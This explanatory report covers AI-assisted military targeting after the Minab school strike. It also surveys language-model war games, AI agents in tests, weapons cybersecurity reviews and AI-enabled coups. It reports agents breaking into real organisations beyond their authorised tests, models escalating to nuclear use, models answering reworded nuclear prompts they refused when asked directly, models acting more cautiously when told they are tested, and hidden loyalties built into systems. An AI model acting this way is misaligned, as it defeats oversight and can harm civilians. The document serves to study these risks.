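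Such a review was not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times notes that it might not have caught the error. But it was feasible. If rechecking the satellite images took 20 minutes per target, 42 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. A team of ten would have needed a little over four days, and the one remaining specialist about two months of working days. Maven had meanwhile cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, which left some time for checking.

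People have drawn opposite lessons about automation from the strike. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer sees in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That is one developer's opinion, and a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates people gave it is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the article NDTV carried, that more AI could help, for example by comparing each target with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. The function Palantir added is similar. Such a check could well have stopped this strike if someone had had time to read the warning.

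David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His statement is not evidence from the inquiry. If he is right, a human in the loop approved the attack on the school with the wrong information on the screen.

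### What outsiders can learn from wreckage and video

Outsiders could work out what had hit the school at Minab long before they heard anything about Maven. Within about a week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 videos and photographs from social media. Reuters showed satellite images and videos to the munitions specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who thought that several explosive weapons had hit the school and the base at almost the same time. He warned that investigators would normally want remnants before assigning responsibility (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). But Tomahawk fragments could not have shown that staff expected their software to check old intelligence, which only someone who had been inside the process or had investigated it could reveal.

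Drone wreckage can reveal somewhat more, because part of the decision may happen on board. If a drone has no radio receiver and no fibre-optic cable, nobody could have approved its target after launch. Someone may still have given it the coordinates of a particular building beforehand, or it may have selected the target itself. If it has a powerful processor, as the V2U does, it might be able to recognise targets.

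The memory chip is more useful than either, if it survives and an inspector can read it. A stored picture of one radar station suggests that a person chose that station. A list of vehicle types and a search area suggests that the software was supposed to choose the target. An inspector would still want the flight log, because a pilot may have taken over before the attack.

Video is less informative about whether a person or software chose the target. Attack footage often shows a box around a vehicle, and the box looks the same whether the pilot drew it or the software did. If the picture breaks up and the drone still hits, it probably had terminal guidance, although it may just have kept flying straight. The attacker usually decides which videos to release, so they probably include few misses or attacks on the wrong people.

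Recovered drones are a skewed sample too. A drone that explodes as intended destroys much of its own electronics, so inspectors learn most from drones that crashed, ran out of power or failed to explode. They can find out a lot about what those drones were built to do, but much less about the attacks that killed people.

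## Can an AI model or an intruder misuse a weapon

In the wars described so far, armed forces gave their weapons whatever autonomy they had. It is a separate question whether an AI model or an intruder could fire a weapon without permission. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, runs on a computer that usually has no connection to any weapon. To fire one, the model would need four things:

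1. **Access:** a connection to the network that controls the weapon.
2. **Valid commands:** orders that the weapon accepts as coming from an authorised user.
3. **Arming:** someone or something has completed the physical steps, such as loading a launcher and switching it out of standby.
4. **No human interlock:** the weapon can fire without a separate action by a person, such as pressing a button wired to the firing circuit.

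If any of these is missing, the weapon doesn't fire. But a single action can meet the last two requirements, as in 2003, when the order to ready Patriot launchers was enough to make the system shoot down an American F/A-18.

A model can also cause harm without meeting any of the four conditions. If it recommends the wrong target and an officer accepts the advice, the officer's own side supplies the access, commands, arming and consent.

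| Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| War games with language models | What a model would advise or choose, but none of the four conditions |
| AI agents that broke into real systems during tests | Access, and whether a model stays within its task |
| Reviews of weapons cybersecurity | Access and valid commands |
| Misuse by people in command | All four, because commanders already have them or can order others to supply them |

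### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by copies of the same language model. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, one peaceful, one that began after an invasion and one that began after a cyberattack.

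"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" reports simulations in which one of five language models controlled all eight countries. Each action was scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. No model's score fell significantly in any scenario, and GPT-3.5's more than doubled in the peaceful scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them about once per simulation, counting all eight countries, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used them about 20 times. One of GPT-4-Base's stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training seems to matter a great deal, although all five models are now old.

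That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether the models were more aggressive than the officials they might advise. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Three GPT models simulated similar teams in the same crisis. Each team recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half of the game, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

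GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. The same was true of GPT-4 for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

However, every model was more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon, but only for automated targeting. The models were poor substitutes for a real staff. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their decisions. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one priority was to avoid escalation.

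Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

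All-out nuclear war broke out three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions, which became all-out war under an accident rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so the rule may have raised the other rates of nuclear use too. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, but in the paper it is both the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and the share with tactical nuclear use.

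A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from comparing a rate per choice with a rate per game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per choice. The rest of the gap could come from the deadlines, the accident rule, the different models or the rivalry that builds up over a long game.

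### Do these games predict anything?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that text-based war games provide data about language models, not about how people would fight. Nobody dies in these games, and a model has no career or city to lose. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy deals far more with threats and resolve than with accepting defeat.

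One reply is that a model advising a military staff also only produces text. It may behave much the same in a real crisis as in an invented one, because it receives a written description either way. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but added that models already help shape human strategists' discussions.

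Rivera and colleagues also told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and didn't mention a simulation. The models may have guessed that they were in one. If so, the test could understate the danger, because models can behave better when they know someone is testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average was 20.72. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the overall average fell to 7.29, and each model's own average also fell.

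The added sentence also changed which factor most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of winning mattered most for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties mattered most for 12. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and the experiment doesn't show which set of answers is closer to what a military user would get.

The results also depend on other parts of the prompt. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), models playing out a border crisis found peaceful ways to end it, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers can't say which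 difference from Payne's games mattered.

Other tests also found that wording matters. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models playing out a dispute over Greenland escalated in 10.7% of cases at first and in 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes the choice to launch. Several of its nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but none refused when the same decision was worded differently.

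This sensitivity makes any single percentage a poor forecast. It is also dangerous, because a real staff would give a model objectives and deadlines, the conditions under which models escalated most. Models can also give different answers to identical questions. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation, so a staff that uses a model should at least repeat the question and vary its wording.

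### AI agents that went beyond their tests

The models' choices in the war games had no effect outside the game. But AI agents, which are models that can run programs and use other software by themselves, have broken into real systems. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

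In these incidents, agents with a task to complete reached systems that their testers had not authorised them to enter, despite instructions and test boundaries. This is evidence about the first condition, access, but not about whether an agent could arm a launcher or get past a human interlock, because no weapon is known to have been involved.

An agent would probably find it harder to reach a weapon from outside a military network, since armed forces usually keep weapons off the public internet and encrypt their commands. But if a unit connected an agent to its command network to plan missions, the agent would already have access and perhaps the ability to send some valid commands. Its permissions would then matter more than the network's outer defences, and a physical interlock would matter most, because the agent could not close the interlock's circuit with a software command.

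There is no publicly documented case of a general-purpose AI model firing a real weapon without permission or taking control of one. The nearest known case is a hobby project in which a developer connected OpenAI's software to a motorised rifle that moved and fired on his spoken commands. OpenAI cut off his access in January 2025. The developer had supplied all four conditions himself, so the model did not take control of anything. A military incident could have remained secret, but nothing public suggests that one has happened.

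### What reviews of weapons cybersecurity found

Human intruders have had more opportunity than AI models to show what they can do with a weapon, at least in authorised tests. GAO, Congress's auditor, has reviewed the results of these tests for years.

In October 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Pentagon's testers routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development, according to Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018). The problem potentially affected a portfolio of major weapons with planned spending of about $1.66 trillion, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

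In one test GAO described, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another case, engineers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Some officials thought their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic. ExecutiveGov reported that GAO made no recommendations at that point and that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department was continuously strengthening its defences.

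Two years later, the Pentagon had begun to emphasise cybersecurity, but GAO called the results "inconsistent". *Pentagon neglects cybersecurity in weapons programs, resulting in higher costs and delays* (Doubleday, 2020) reports that major programmes often still left cybersecurity out of their key requirements. This is risky, and it is also expensive because engineers then have to change an existing design.

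By 2021, programmes had better access to experts, more testing and more guidance, but some contracts still didn't specify what security the manufacturer had to deliver. After examining five programmes, GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps explain to their programmes how to write security requirements into contracts.

Even after those changes, GAO warned Hegseth in a letter dated 2 June that weak cybersecurity practices could compromise the military's agility, according to MeriTalk. The known improvements are mostly in procedures. Outsiders can't tell how many vulnerabilities engineers have fixed in any particular weapon, because publishing a list would help attackers. Even a count might not be very reassuring, since an intruder may need only one vulnerability that engineers missed.

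These reviews are strong evidence that outsiders could gain access to some weapons' computers and issue commands that the computers accept, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could fire a live weapon. Testers could have "full control" of a system even if no missile was armed or someone still had to press a button to fire. An intruder could also do harm without firing anything, by shutting down a defence during an attack or by corrupting the information its crew relies on, which might lead the crew to fire the weapon themselves.

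### When the person in command is the danger

A commander already has access to a weapon, so the main obstacle to misusing it is that other people may refuse to help. In August 1991, officers of Alpha, an elite Soviet unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But refusal doesn't always work. When the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and went ahead with the crackdown.

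Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse an order. Suppose a commander orders 100 drones to attack a crowd of protesters. Each drone has a crew of six, any of whom can stop it from attacking, and each person has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about 26 of the 100 crews will not attack (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%). If one operator controls all the drones, there is a 95% chance that all 100 attack. If the software carries out the order without an operator, only the commander can stop the attack.

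In practice, soldiers don't decide independently whether to refuse an order. One refusal may encourage others, and fear of punishment may stop everyone from refusing. Soldiers have also carried out massacres on orders, so a machine that reliably refused unlawful attacks could be safer than a conscript who is afraid to disobey. The danger comes from a machine that obeys every order it recognises as coming from an authorised person.

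Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group seize power by removing the need for many soldiers and officials to cooperate. They also worry about secret loyalties, which a developer could build into a system so that it serves one person while appearing to serve the state. They propose rules against using AI to assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and arrangements that keep a few people from having sole control of the most capable systems.

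Requiring weapons to refuse unlawful orders is attractive but hard to implement. A drone's camera might show that a crowd is unarmed, but not which of two rival governments is the lawful one, since both would claim to be. Language models are also too unreliable to make these decisions, as some answered a nuclear question when it was worded one way and refused when it was worded another. A weapon that refused too often would endanger troops who needed it. Whoever controls the software updates could also remove the rule.

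Dividing authority over autonomous weapons is a safeguard that doesn't require software to understand the law. A state could require approval from two officials in separate chains of command before the weapons are used inside its borders, with hardware that enforces the second approval. It could also keep control of software updates away from the commanders who use the weapons. Both measures would slow the response to a genuine emergency, and they would fail if the officials conspired. But a plotter would have to recruit more people, any of whom might report the plan.

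The safeguards under discussion in the United States cover less of this danger. Suppliers' contract limits and the Senate's proposed ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would not stop a commander from sending ordinary drones against civilians. The Senate's draft would require targeting records that could help a court convict the people responsible for an unlawful attack, but those people might control the court after a successful coup.
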